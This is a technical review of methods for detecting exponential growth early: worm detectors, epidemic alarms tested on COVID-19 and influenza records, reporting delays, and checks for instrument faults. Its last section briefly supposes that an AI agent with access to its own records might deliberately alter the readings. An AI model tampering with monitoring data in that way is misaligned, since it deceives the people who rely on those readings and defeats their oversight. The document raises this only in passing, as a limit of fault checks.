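Zou and colleagues simulated a monitor covering 2²⁰ unused addresses, about a million, or one in every 4,096 on the internet. The filter started once three successive readings exceeded twice the average background. The simulated Code Red worm began on ten of 360,000 vulnerable machines, and the filter started after 128 minutes. The worm had infected 1% of vulnerable machines by minute 199 and 2% by minute 223. By then the estimate of α had settled, though it was still rough.

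Across 100 runs, the worm took between 200 and 258 minutes to infect 2% of its targets, because of chance at the start. The filter worked about equally well in all of them, partly because a worm that spread sooner also triggered the filter sooner. For Slammer, with a reading every second, the estimate had settled by the time the worm had infected 1% of its targets, 45 seconds after the worm started.

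Detecting a worm at the same infection percentage leaves much less time to respond if the worm spreads faster. With 1% of its targets infected, the simulated Code Red was about two and a half hours away from infecting half of them, while Slammer was about 50 seconds away. Zou and colleagues accept that only an automatic response could stop a worm as fast as Slammer.

The interval between readings also has to suit the worm's speed. The filter overestimated Slammer's α, especially with five-second rather than one-second readings, because newly infected machines infect others before the next reading and the model ignores this. With five-second readings the assumed α was 0.47, but continuous growth at that rate multiplies the number of infected machines by 1.59 between readings, which the model treats as an α of 0.59. An operator who only needs the doubling time can avoid the error by calculating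 the continuous growth rate r as ln(1 + α). Choosing the interval is harder, because nobody knows a new worm's speed in advance. Zou and colleagues suggest running several filters in parallel, each with a different interval.

The filter gave smoother estimates when its input was a corrected count of infected machines instead of the number of probes. The correction uses q, the chance that an infected machine hits a watched address in a given minute. Dividing the number of new senders in that minute by q estimates how many infected machines the monitor had not yet seen. With a million watched addresses, q is about 8.4% for Code Red. If 1,000 senders have already appeared and 84 new ones appear in the next minute, there are probably about 1,000 more, or 2,000 in total. With 16,384 addresses, q is only 0.14%, and each new sender adds about 730 to the estimate. The corrected count was very noisy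 in a simulation with 16,384 addresses.

In *An Effective Architecture and Algorithm for Detecting Worms with Various Scan*, Wu and colleagues used only the increase in the number of senders to detect worms. Their method detected a worm like Code Red once it had infected 4% of vulnerable machines.

The filter detected the simulated Code Red worm only after 1% to 2% of its targets were infected, when the worm was already obvious on a graph. At 1%, it was sending the monitor about 315 probes a minute, on top of an average background of 29.5. The filter started when about 440 machines, or 0.12%, were infected, so confirming the growth took another three to four doublings. The delay formula for a growing signal implies that a sequential test given the growth rate and the noise could have detected the worm after about 82 minutes, with 115 machines infected, while giving only one false alarm a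 year.

The extra delay would be worthwhile if it prevented false alarms, but these simulations don't test that. The simulated background was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8. Three successive readings above the trigger level of 59 would then occur by chance less than once in a million years, so the simulations contained no false surges for the filter to reject. Rohloff and Başar point out that Zou and colleagues do not discuss how the filter's false alarm rate relates to its speed. Calculating that relationship would require a numerical rule for when the estimate has settled.

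The simulated noise was probably also too small. Zou and colleagues scaled it from one network's hourly counts and call the scaling very rough. If the noise in successive minutes is independent, the same hourly counts give a standard deviation of at least 15. Normal noise of that size would start the filter about once a month.

### A change test followed by a growth test

*Design and Evaluation of a Fast and Robust Worm Detection Algorithm* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2014), a patent application, describes a method that avoids choosing an interval between readings because it uses the gaps between individual arrivals. An arrival is a sender that contacts the network without being asked. A CUSUM first checks whether arrivals have become more frequent. If they have, a second test checks whether they are growing exponentially.

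The CUSUM is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + μ − Xₙ − pμ)

where Xₙ is the latest gap, μ is the average gap under normal conditions, and pμ is an allowance that keeps the sum from rising when nothing has changed. Suppose 2.5 senders normally arrive each second, so μ is 0.4 seconds, and the operator wants to detect a doubling of that rate. The average gap would fall by 0.2 seconds, and Bu and colleagues set the allowance at about half the fall, here 0.1. A gap of 0.2 seconds then adds 0.1 to the sum, and a gap of 0.4 seconds subtracts 0.1.

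When the sum crosses its threshold, the method fits a growth curve to the arrivals since the sum last left zero. The curve has the form

b + a·exp(rt)

where b is the background rate, estimated from recent traffic, and a and r describe the possible worm. For arrivals at times T₁ to Tₙ, the fit maximizes the log-likelihood

Σ ln(b + a·exp(rTⱼ)) − [bTₙ + (a/r)(exp(rTₙ) − 1)]

The sum is large if the curve is high at the times senders arrived. The part in brackets is the total number of arrivals the curve predicts. Subtracting it prevents a curve from fitting well just by being high everywhere. The method doesn't need to know when the worm started, because starting the clock later changes a but not r.

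The alarm goes off if the estimate of r exceeds a small tolerated rate r₀ by about 3.8 standard errors. After a steady burst, the fitted r should be near zero and trigger no alarm. Bu and colleagues intend the threshold to correspond to a confidence level of 99.99%. The actual false alarm rate is probably higher than the nominal 0.01%, because the method repeats the test after each arrival and uses data selected because arrivals had sped up.

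Bu and colleagues tested the method on firewall traffic recorded during the Slammer outbreak. The alarm came 16 seconds after the first Slammer probe, or about two doublings, when the arrival rate had risen from 2.5 to about 6.5 a second. They count 60 infected machines at that point and 72,516 by the end. The 60 are probably only the machines that had already probed this network, since exponential growth to four arrivals a second above the initial rate adds up to about 50 extra arrivals. The worldwide number would have been higher.

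Their 2006 conference paper of the same title reports tests on several years of traffic records that included the Slammer, Witty, Nimda and Blaster worms. The method detected each worm "within a very short time" and before the worm had infected many machines. This is better evidence than the Kalman filter simulations because the background traffic was real. The method also worked with a weaker signal. Slammer's traffic was 1.6 times the background when the method raised the alarm, while the simulated Code Red's traffic was more than ten times the background when the filter detected it.

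The method resembles the generalized likelihood ratio test but needs less computation, because it does the fitting only after a simpler test, the CUSUM, has detected a change. The disadvantage is that it misses growth too weak to trigger the CUSUM.

### Too few sensors

Qin and colleagues found the Kalman filter unsuitable for small networks, because such networks receive very few of the worm's probes.

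The monitor with 15 unused addresses that Rohloff and Başar studied is an extreme case. They gave it an optimal sequential test based on the exact properties of both the worm and the background traffic. Even so, detecting a worm like Code Red before it had infected 10% of vulnerable machines meant accepting an unreasonable rate of false alarms. This is unsurprising given their assumption that each address receives five stray packets an hour of the type Code Red used, or 75 across the monitor. With 10% of its targets infected, Code Red would add about 1.2 an hour.

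Slammer was easier to detect. The same kind of test had a very low false alarm rate if detection could wait until 14% of vulnerable machines were infected. Rohloff and Başar explain that a faster worm changes the gaps between packets more abruptly. Slammer also used a type of packet with much less background traffic, about 0.2 packets per address per hour, so speed may not be the only reason.

Rohloff and Başar conclude that nobody can detect worms quickly and reliably just by watching local unused addresses. This is too strong if "local" includes large blocks of addresses. Zou and colleagues assumed 70,000 times as many addresses as Rohloff and Başar, which easily accounts for the difference in their results. The location of the addresses also matters if a worm doesn't choose its targets evenly. Blaster worked through addresses in sequence, and for worms like this the 2005 version of the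 Kalman filter paper recommends spreading the watched addresses as widely as possible.

Large blocks of unused addresses have since become scarcer. Degen, Kempen and colleagues, in *Through a Smaller Lens*, report that two major monitoring systems shrank by 34% and 96% over ten years. The larger one still had 10.9 million addresses in April 2025, but the smaller one had only 476,000, less than half the number in the Kalman filter simulations.

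Background traffic has also increased, by about a thousandfold at the larger system between 2002 and 2022. In one sampled hour in 2025, that system received 3.5 billion packets, or about 325 per address, roughly 65 times the rate that Rohloff and Başar assumed for Code Red's type of traffic. To stand out equally well, a worm has to double three more times if the noise grows with the square root of the background, or six more times if it grows in proportion to the background. A monitor can avoid some of this noise by keeping a separate count for each network port (the number that identifies the service a packet is meant for), as Zou and colleagues proposed.

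### Forged traffic

Some of the background traffic is deliberate. Chen and Ranka (2005), in *Detecting Internet Worms at Early Stage*, warn that attackers could overwhelm a monitor of unused addresses with traffic, and that ordinary research scans also reach these addresses. They also point out that a single machine can forge the sender addresses on its packets. If the number of forged senders grows exponentially, the traffic looks like a spreading worm.

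To solve this, the monitor has to check that the senders exist. A better growth test would not help, because the count really is growing exponentially. Chen and Ranka propose a system that replies to each apparent sender and counts it only if the response shows that it sent the original packet. Their system also watches failed connections to addresses in use, so it doesn't need a large block of unused addresses.

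Forged traffic is common enough to affect measurements today. In one week of data from the larger monitoring system, Degen and colleagues found two short bursts in which the number of apparent senders reached 79 and 18 times its average. Older rules for recognizing forged packets did not reliably remove the bursts, and the researchers eventually identified them by looking for five-minute periods with more than twice the average number of senders. Zou and colleagues' filter might have rejected these bursts if the number of senders jumped and then fell, but it could not reject a forged count that kept growing at a steady rate.

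### Worms that slow down

The designer of a worm can also choose how fast it spreads. A sequential test with an accurate baseline can detect a slow worm while it is still small, but a monitor that ignores growth below some rate will never detect a worm that stays below that rate. Bu and colleagues suggest 0.0001 as the tolerated rate r₀. If that is per second, a worm growing at that rate doubles every 1.9 hours and could spread from one machine to 100,000 in about 32 hours. A monitor for slow growth therefore needs a lower r₀.

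*Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, a 2006 conference paper by Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues, analyzes the choice of a worm's probing speed as a game between the worm and a detector. The detector runs on every machine and counts failed connection attempts, which random probing produces in large numbers. After too many failures, it cuts the machine off from the network. The worm's designer knows this rule and chooses a constant probing speed. The outcome of the game is the worm's growth rate. Faster probing infects other machines sooner, but the detector also cuts off the infected machine sooner.

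The best detector makes the worm's growth rate the same at every speed high enough to get the machine cut off eventually. Let ν be the highest growth rate that the defender will accept. A machine that takes a time t to use up its permitted failures may then infect, on average,

νt / (1 − exp(−νt))

others before the detector cuts it off. This is close to 1 if t is very short, about 1.6 if t is 1/ν and about 3.2 if t is 3/ν. A slow worm can therefore have a higher reproduction number, but its longer generation time cancels the advantage. Ganesh and colleagues prove that any detector with the same guarantee against worms of constant speed has at least as many false alarms.

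This ideal rule is awkward to implement, so they approximate it with a CUSUM. This keeps the worm's maximum growth rate to at most twice the lowest achievable with the same false alarm probability. With about one false alarm per machine per year and one ordinary failed connection per machine per hour, the worm takes more than a day to grow tenfold if fewer than 4% of addresses are vulnerable. That may be long enough for people to respond. If 25% are vulnerable, tenfold growth could take as little as about six minutes.

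Ganesh and colleagues also simulated worms using nine days of traffic from a corporate network, with 25% of addresses vulnerable. In these simulations, the CUSUM worked better against faster worms. Within 30 minutes, it stopped the slowest worm in 40% of runs and two faster ones in 85% to 90%. An even faster worm never got beyond the first machine.

Pooling evidence improved these results. With pooling, each machine shares its CUSUM total, and the system uses all the totals to estimate what fraction of machines are infected. It uses this fraction as the base rate in Bayes' rule. If the estimate rises from 0.2% to 2%, the threshold on each machine falls by 2.3, so a likelihood ratio a tenth as large is enough to cut a machine off. The slowest worm still spread furthest, but it infected far fewer machines than before, and after 30 minutes the detectors had cut off every infected machine in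 every run.

A detector of this kind limits only the machines that run it. Chen and Ranka object that several similar proposals would have to be used across the whole internet to stop a worm. A company can install the detector on all its own machines, but it would still need a separate monitor to detect a worm spreading elsewhere.

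## Alarms tried on real epidemic records

Unlike recorded worm traffic, real epidemic records rarely show exactly when growth began. Texier, Farouh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Outbreak definition by change point analysis* that there is no agreed standard for deciding this. They gave 15 surveillance experts simulated case counts and told them that each series contained exactly one outbreak. Although the experts could see the whole curve, they misplaced the outbreak's start by 7.5 days on average.

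A delay measured on real data is only as accurate as the start date the researchers chose. Some studies estimate this date from the complete record, and others count from when the rise became obvious.

### Three tests on COVID-19 waves

Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases*, ran MAST, the test based on day-to-day growth ratios, on national case counts from Johns Hopkins University. They set the threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 days, or 27 years. The alarms for the second wave were:

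| Country | Alarm in 2020 | Average delay in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 June | about 4 days |
| France | 7 July | under 20 days |
| United Kingdom | 11 July | under 6 days |
| Italy | 18 July | about 3 days |
| Germany | 19 July | under 13 days |

The delays in the last column come from simulations, not from the real waves. The researchers estimated each country's underlying growth curve from the complete record, simulated noise around it and measured how long MAST took to raise an alarm. They also extrapolated the false alarm rate from simulations, because nine months of data cannot confirm a rate of one in 27 years.

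The Italian alarm could not have come on 18 July in practice. Before calculating the growth ratios, Braca and colleagues smoothed the counts with a 21-day moving average that used later days as well as earlier ones. If the average was centered on each day, the ratio for 18 July needed counts up to 29 July. They acknowledge that live use would require a different filter. A filter that uses only past days would not need later counts, but a plain 21-day average of past days lags by about ten days.

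On the Italian record, lowering the permitted false alarm rate from one in 10,000 days to one in a billion delayed the alarm by nine days, from 18 to 27 July. In simulations, the average delay rose by only about five days, but this is a single wave, so the difference may be chance. Even nine days is a fairly small delay for a much stricter limit. Using hospital patients instead of new cases caused a longer delay, moving the alarm under the original limit from 18 July to 10 August.

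MAST tests whether cases are growing at all, however slowly. In the second wave they grew by 1% to 6% a day, doubling every 12 to 70 days, compared with 6% to 40% a day in the first. Braca and colleagues argue that governments reacted late, since Italy introduced severe restrictions only in early November, but an alarm in July did not show that such restrictions were already justified. The test can be set to ignore growth below a chosen rate, which would make its alarms easier to act on.

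In their companion paper, Braca and colleagues ran MAST on data from ten US states at the one-in-a-billion setting. For many of the states, using the lowest or the highest of the ten thresholds moved the alarm by only a few days.

Liang and colleagues applied the window-limited likelihood-ratio test to the 2021 Delta wave in Wayne County in Michigan, New York City, and Hamilton County in Ohio, using *New York Times* case counts divided by population. They estimated the baseline from 26 May to 14 June and started monitoring on 15 June. The test used a 20-day window and had a nominal false alarm rate of one in 1,000 days. It modelled the outbreak as a bell-shaped wave of unknown height, width and timing, rather than as unlimited exponential growth. Such a wave grows almost exponentially at first.

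In all three counties the statistic stayed near zero, then crossed its threshold around late July and kept climbing. That is a clear signal, but the paper gives no start date for the wave and no simpler detector for comparison, so the alarms may have come early or late. Three counties over about 40 days also provide little evidence about false alarms. If each county averaged one false alarm per 100 days, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing none.

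The true rate is probably higher than one in 1,000 days because the input was a four-day moving average. Neighboring readings share three of their four days, but the test treats them as independent. If the daily noise is independent, this overlap makes the variance of a long sum of readings four times what it would be for independent readings. The 20 baseline readings also cover only about five separate four-day periods.

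Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, looked at the first 200 days of the pandemic from 22 January 2020 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and St. Louis County, Missouri. They added artificial Poisson noise averaging one case a day to imitate a background of other infections.

The robust CUSUM is an ordinary CUSUM set for the smallest change worth detecting, here from one case a day to two. Any larger rise makes the running total climb faster, so the operator doesn't need to know its size. A day with x cases adds x·ln 2 − 1 to the total, and the alarm threshold of 6.9 guarantees at least 1,000 days between false alarms on average. A second version reduces data collection by skipping some readings when the total falls below zero, and it skips more the further the total has fallen.

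Both versions raised the alarm within a week of the marked rise in cases, which came in mid-March, a few days after day 50. A third version, which decided by coin toss whether to use each reading, also detected the outbreak but was less consistently quick. The skipping version's result is useful where readings are expensive, because in simulations that version could skip half of the readings before a change with little extra delay.

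This was an easy test of early detection, however. The researchers had created the baseline noise, so they knew its distribution exactly, and the first wave rose quickly from almost nothing. Twelve cases in one day are enough to raise this CUSUM from zero to its alarm threshold. A simple limit of six cases a day would probably have done about as well, since it would give a false alarm about every 1,700 days on the same background.

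### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In *Application of change point analysis to daily influenza-like illness emergency department visits*, Kass-Hout, Xu and colleagues compared a modified version of the EARS rule C2 with change point analysis, which divides a record into periods with different averages. They used the daily percentage of emergency visits that were for flu-like illness in four neighboring US states from October 2008 to October 2010.

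The main method adds up each day's deviation from the overall mean. The running sum changes direction where the average changes, so its most extreme point marks the likely change. The method tests that point against 1,000 resampled series, splits the record there if the change is significant, and repeats the process on each part. It found 32 change points over the two years, 14 of them upward.

One was on 27 April 2009, when the average share of visits for flu-like illness rose by 3 percentage points. C2 also raised an alarm that day and on each of the next five days. The US government had declared a public health emergency on 26 April, so some of the extra visits may have come from worried people rather than more infections. The share fell again in May.

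Change point analysis appears to give an earlier warning than C2 of the larger autumn wave. It dates a rise of 0.26 points to 25 July and another of 0.8 points to 14 August, while C2's first alarm was on 16 August. Kass-Hout and colleagues suggest that the July change might have given health authorities more time to prepare.

The average changed on 25 July, but no one could have known that at the time. The method found this change only in its sixth round of splitting, when it examined the period between change points on 26 May and 22 August. It had located the August change point using data from the following months. On 26 July, an analyst would have had only one or two days of slightly higher readings. The other two change point methods in the study did not find the July change even with the complete record.

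To measure the warning time fairly, a researcher would have to rerun the analysis for each day with only the data up to then, and note when the July change first appeared and whether it stayed, since early change points can move or disappear as more readings arrive. Kass-Hout and colleagues shared results with influenza experts at CDC throughout both seasons, and report that the method helped them choose which of more than 500 daily charts to investigate. This is evidence that the method was useful for sorting alarms, but not that it gave early warning.

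### Changes in the growth rate

Sometimes an epidemic is already growing and the question is whether its growth has sped up, for example because of a new variant. A count above the old baseline doesn't answer this, since the count was expected to rise anyway, so the monitor has to detect an increase in the growth rate.

A small bend takes a while to show. Suppose the logarithm of the count has independent daily noise with standard deviation σ, and the growth rate rises by δ per day. After t days the logarithm is δt above the old trend. Adding up the information as for a growing signal gives an approximate delay of

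T ≈ (6σ² ln γ / δ²)^(1/3)

For one false alarm in 1,000 days, this gives:

| Rise in the daily growth rate | Delay with 10% noise | Delay with 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 16 days | 25 days |
| 3 percentage points | 8 days | 12 days |
| 10 percentage points | 3.5 days | 5.5 days |

These figures assume that the old growth rate is known exactly. An estimate of that rate from three weeks of data with 10% noise has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points a day. This error hardly matters for a rise of 10 points, but it makes a rise of 1 point much harder to recognize. So even with perfect reporting, a modest acceleration can easily take two or three weeks to confirm.

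A hidden Markov model can track such changes by assuming that the process is always in one of several unobserved states and occasionally switches between them. Ma uses one in *Detecting the change of the exponential growth rate* to estimate the growth rate and detect changes in it. Suppose the states are slow and fast growth, with a 1% chance each day of switching from slow to fast. Each day the model allows for a possible switch, then updates the probability of each state using the new count. If three successive counts are each five times as probable under fast growth as under slow growth, the probability of fast growth rises from near zero to 5%, 23% and 61%. Ma applied the method retrospectively to early COVID-19 cases in British Columbia and reports that the results showed both the method's effectiveness and its limitations.

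*Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026) also uses hidden states, three of them, each with its own transmission rate. It tests repeatedly for increases in transmission while limiting the false discovery rate (the expected share of alarms that are false) instead of the mean time to false alarm. Software for hidden Markov models can calculate each day's probabilities from the whole record, including later days. This is fine for studying an epidemic afterwards, but it would make a back-tested alarm appear to go off earlier than it could have in real time.

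An alarm's performance also depends on whether it uses cumulative or daily counts. *Detecting Change Signs with Differential MDL Change Statistics for COVID-19 Pandemic Analysis* (2020) fits a straight line to the logarithm of cumulative cases and looks for changes in its slope. Cumulative counts are smooth, but they react slowly. If daily cases have been growing by 10% a day and suddenly level off, the cumulative total is still growing by about 5% a day ten days later. A second wave is also hard to see in a total dominated by the first. The paper also uses a model that avoids these problems by working with daily cases directly, without assuming any pattern of growth.

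*Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* reports the largest of these COVID-19 tests. Its method, LRTrend, estimates the growth rate over a recent window and raises an alarm when the rate is unusually high. The researchers tried it on 12 types of data from US hospital regions between January 2021 and June 2022, and looked for 488 upswings in 152 regions. They allowed a false positive rate of 5% and counted a missed upswing as a 60-day delay.

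With a three-week window, the three best data sources (hospital admissions, confirmed cases and insurance claims) each detected 80% to 95% of upswings, with an average delay of less than two weeks. Sources such as doctor visits and survey reports of testing detected 30% to 50%. The weakest, including the share of tests that were positive, mostly detected less than 20% and took more than a month.

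Combining sources helped most when each was weak. LRTrend converts each source's result into a standard score, adds the scores and divides by the square root of the number of sources. Four independent sources that each score 1.5 give a combined score of 3. Averaging growth rates across regions with similar past epidemics also helped, and often caught another 10% to 20% of upswings. Averaging across regions linked by travel or commuting made detection worse.

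The results for the best sources are probably too favorable, because the researchers used the same three sources to decide, in hindsight, when the upswings had occurred. Reassuringly, cases and claims still performed well when the researchers defined the upswings by hospital admissions alone. The 488 upswings are also far from independent. Each region had about three, and in the San Jose region these were the Delta wave and two Omicron waves. A method that suits those waves would score well in many regions at once.

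A 5% false positive rate would be high for an alarm that triggers action. If the rate applies to days, an average region would have had about 18 days with false alarms over the 17 months, and on a quiet day seven or eight of the 152 regions would have a false alarm.

### Late and revised reports

Most of these tests used counts in which the latest days were as complete as the earlier ones. A health agency rarely has such counts. Cases from the last few days are still arriving, which makes recent growth look slower than it is. In this invented example, true cases grow by 10% a day:

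| | Four days ago | Three days ago | Two days ago | Yesterday | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 |
| Share reported so far | 100% | 95% | 85% | 70% | 40% |
| Cases visible today | 100 | 105 | 103 | 93 | 59 |

Before the counts are final, an epidemic growing by 10% can appear to be shrinking. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* warns that simple growth estimates are therefore likely to understate how serious an outbreak is. A back-test on the final counts would show the growth immediately.

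An agency can leave out the incomplete days, which adds that many days to the delay. It can also use past reporting patterns to estimate the missing cases, a method called nowcasting, but this adds uncertainty. A simpler approach is to save each day's first report and compare first reports with each other. If 40% of cases are always reported on the first day, the first reports grow at the correct 10%.

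But the share reported on the first day doesn't stay constant. *Nowcast-It*, a set of tools for correcting reporting delays, assumes that reporting patterns are more likely to stay similar over a few weeks than over a whole epidemic. If the share falls from 40% to 30% over a week, measured daily growth is about 4 percentage points too low. When the laboratory catches up, the same error appears as extra growth.

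Percentages need separate checks from case counts. Late reports usually only raise case counts, but *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* explains that they can raise or lower percentages, because the numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds. A percentage such as the share of emergency visits that are for flu can therefore show a rise that later disappears.

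In *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) at the UK Health Security Agency review studies of data that might give early warning, such as symptom searches or virus levels in sewage. They call the warning time calculated from final data a "best case". If an indicator rises two weeks before hospital admissions but takes a week to reach the agency, the useful warning is one week. Some of the apparent warning can also come from how the measures are defined. Admissions rise before the number of occupied beds because patients stay for several days, so the earlier rise gives an agency little new information.

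They recommend testing on the data as they stood on each past day. COVIDcast, a US collection of COVID-19 data, makes this possible because it records when each value was issued. Where nobody kept the old versions, researchers can imitate them. In one study reviewed by Mellor and colleagues, researchers removed the latest four days of sewage data to allow for laboratory processing. This reproduces the delay but not the later corrections. A test described as "real-time" may only have excluded later days, and could still have used corrected values for the earlier ones.

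*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) reexamined a comparison between a Google forecasting system and the combined forecast published by CDC. Google's system made its forecasts retrospectively from corrected data, while the CDC forecasters had only the reports available at the time. Unreliable early reports had misled the CDC forecasters, particularly for Washington DC and Puerto Rico.

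A revised Google system then submitted forecasts in real time during the 2025–26 season and ranked first for all three diseases. The original comparison was unfair, but the later success suggests that the approach had merit. Outbreak alarms also need to be tested in real time, with their settings fixed in advance.

### Changes in testing and weekly cycles

A constant rate of under-reporting cancels out of growth ratios. Braca and colleagues rely on this when they dismiss concerns about the lower testing rate in Italy's first wave. Changes in testing, however, affect the ratios. If the number of infections stays level but testing finds 2% more of them each day, cases grow by 2% a day and MAST will eventually raise an alarm.

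The share of tests that came back positive was among LRTrend's weakest data sources, although it is the obvious correction for the number of tests. The LRTrend paper suggests that this share also changes with who gets tested and how readily people seek care. Hospital admissions depend less on testing policy but come later.

Reporting also follows the working week, so comparing Monday with Sunday may show a large rise every week. Averaging over whole weeks removes this cycle. MAST's 21-day average does this well because each new ratio depends on the difference between two daily counts three weeks apart, which fall on the same weekday. The four-day average in the county tests leaves much of the cycle in the data.

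Smoothing doesn't remove a large reporting error. If a laboratory clears a backlog and one day's count is three times its normal level, the 21-day average rises by about 9.5%. With the noise level typical of the 14 countries, that day adds as much to MAST's total as 23 days of steady 2% growth, because the test squares each deviation. The test needs a limit on how much any one day can contribute, and Braca and colleagues suggest robust statistics as a possible remedy.

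### Choosing the wave and the threshold afterwards

Researchers usually test alarms on waves they already know about. Liang and colleagues began monitoring when cases looked flat, a few weeks before a known wave. An operator doesn't know when a wave is coming, and must also run the detector through all the months without one. Those months produce most of the false alarms, so a test that leaves them out is a poor measure of the share of alarms that are true.

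Hindsight also helps in choosing the baseline. A researcher with the complete record can pick a period known to be quiet, but an operator may include an earlier outbreak that nobody detected, as Texier and colleagues warn, and so set the baseline too high.

Choosing the threshold on the same record used to test the detector makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose a researcher has 100 quiet readings followed by a wave, and sets the threshold just above the highest quiet reading. The detector then has no false alarms on that record, and it catches the wave as early as any single-reading rule can without one. But if the readings are independent and nothing changes, the next quiet reading has a 1 in 101 chance of being higher than all 100 before it. On new quiet readings, the detector will therefore give a false alarm about once every 100 readings on average.

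The size of the problem depends on how many choices the researcher made after seeing the data. LRTrend searched all combinations of its 12 sources for the best one and acknowledges that this overfits the data. Using every source instead lost at most 5% of detection power, so this choice hardly affected the results. Few of the other studies include such a check on their smoothing windows, baseline periods or starting dates.

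## Checking whether the instrument is at fault

A statistical test can show that readings have changed, but not why. Before treating an alarm as a sign of growth, an operator has to rule out faults in collecting, testing and counting that raise the readings when the quantity being measured hasn't changed.

### Faults that imitate growth

| Fault | What the data look like | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate records | Total records rise but distinct ones don't | Count distinct identifiers |
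| Backlog released at once | One very high reading, often after several low ones | Recount by the date of the event, not of the report |
| More testing | Cases rise in step with tests | Divide by the number of tests |
| Changed definition | A lasting step on the day of the change | Apply both definitions to the same records |
| Contamination | The same find in unrelated samples that one laboratory handled together | Run a blank sample alongside the real ones |
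| Failing sensor | All counts from one sensor drift together or stick at a ceiling | Measure something known to be constant |

Most of these faults produce a step or a spike, which is usually easy to tell from a growth curve in the raw readings, but smoothing hides the difference. If a daily count jumps from 100 to 200 and stays there, its seven-day average climbs to 200 over a week (114, 129, 143 and so on), which looks like growth of about 10% a day.

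Two of the faults can produce a real exponential curve. More testing produces one if the number of tests grows exponentially. Duplicates can produce one if a program resends every request that gets no answer. The extra requests slow the server, so more requests go unanswered, and the total multiplies although the number of users hasn't changed.

### Dividing by total activity

Many faults affect everything the instrument measures, so dividing by a measure of total activity removes them. Rain, for example, dilutes sewage, and laboratories lose a varying part of each sample. In *A deep dive into Biobot's approach to normalizing viral abundance data*, Imakaev and Harrison (2026) describe the standard remedy of dividing the amount of a pathogen by the amount of a marker that people always add to sewage. The marker is often pepper mild mottle virus, a plant virus. Rain that halves the pathogen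 reading also halves the marker reading, so the ratio stays the same.

Dividing by the marker adds the marker's own noise. If the pathogen and marker readings have independent errors of 10% and 20%, their ratio has an error of about 22%, which is worse than the pathogen reading alone. Imakaev and Harrison found that neither this marker nor the sewage flow was good enough alone. Their company, Biobot, combines both with a measure of how much material the laboratory recovers.

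Dividing by a total can also make a stable quantity appear to grow. If one organism supplies half of the genetic material in a sample and then disappears, every other organism's share doubles. Many unrelated series then rise by the same factor at once, which growth in a single organism would not cause.

### Constants, repeats and blanks

Measuring something known to be constant shows how much the instrument varies on its own. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches sewage for dangerous pathogens, added the same concentration of artificial tracer to two sewage samples and read about a billion pairs of short genetic sequences from each. Its *NAO Updates, January 2025* reports that the tracer turned up 43 times in one sample and 117 times in the other. With only Poisson noise, two counts that average 80 would rarely differ by more than 25. Two samples are too few to estimate the overdispersion,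 but weekly counts from such an instrument could nearly triple with no change in the sewage.

Repeating a measurement helps locate a fault. If a laboratory tests the same sample again and the high reading disappears, the laboratory probably caused it. If the high reading recurs, the fault could still lie in how the sample was collected, which only a fresh sample from the same place would expose.

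A negative control is a sample that should not contain the target. In *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins*, a laboratory split one sewage sample into four portions and added engineered virus particles to three, leaving the fourth as a negative control. If the engineered sequences had also appeared in the fourth, contamination would have been a likely explanation.

Past negative samples serve a similar purpose, and the more there are, the stronger the evidence. Discover reports that when researchers found measles virus in Houston sewage, all 821 samples from the same area over the previous 31 months had been negative. The false positive rate is therefore probably below 0.4% (the upper 95% limit is about 3 divided by 821). That makes a single positive sample fairly convincing, but at that limit a network testing 1,000 samples a week could still get three or four false positives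 a week.

### What a second sensor adds

Suppose each of two sensors raises an alarm in 90% of the periods when growth has begun and in 1% of those when it hasn't. The odds of growth before any alarm are 1 to 1,000. An alarm from one sensor has a likelihood ratio of 90, so by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of growth to about 8%.

If the sensors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two alarms have a combined ratio of 8,100, which raises the probability of real growth to 89%. If the second sensor stays silent, the probability falls from 8% to about 0.9%, because that sensor would have detected real growth nine times out of ten. Silence from a less sensitive sensor would lower the probability only a little.

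Sensors that use the same test kit or data feed can fail together. The next table keeps each sensor's false alarm rate at 1% but lets some of the false alarms have a common cause, which sets off both sensors:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Probability of growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 89% |
| 1% | 4,100 | 80% |
| 10% | 750 | 43% |
| 50% | 160 | 14% |

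Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't solve this, because they can share a fault. If a shared fault sets off every sensor in a fraction c of quiet periods, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/c, however many sensors agree. In the 10% row, c is 0.1%, so their agreement cannot raise the probability above 50%. An operator gains more from adding one sensor that works differently.

*Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids* (2026) gives figures for two instruments that do work differently, sewage tests and reports of clinical cases. Over six months, 63 of 11,598 samples from 147 US treatment plants contained measles RNA. The odds of a clinical case within seven days were 14.7 times as high for positive samples as for negative ones, with a 95% range of 8.6 to 24.6. Because positive samples were rare, this odds ratio is close to the likelihood ratio of one positive sample. It is much lower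 than the 90 in the example, but some of the apparent false positives may have come from undiagnosed infections.

A shared fault can also make every sensor miss the same signal. In Wisconsin in February 2026, a widely used sewage test detected measles from one patient before anyone reported the case, but missed a second patient who had a different genotype, B3. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* reports that the test's developers released a modified version after health officials identified the problem. Until then, negative results from the test, even across many towns, would have been weak evidence that B3 was absent. Sequencing is a useful second instrument in such cases because it does not depend on recognizing one short target. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes a Yale surveillance program in which targeted sequencing of the Covid virus closely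 tracked both a mutation-specific test and clinical results.

All these checks are for accidental faults. They may fail if a person or an AI agent with access to its own records deliberately alters the readings.

### The missing English cases of October 2020

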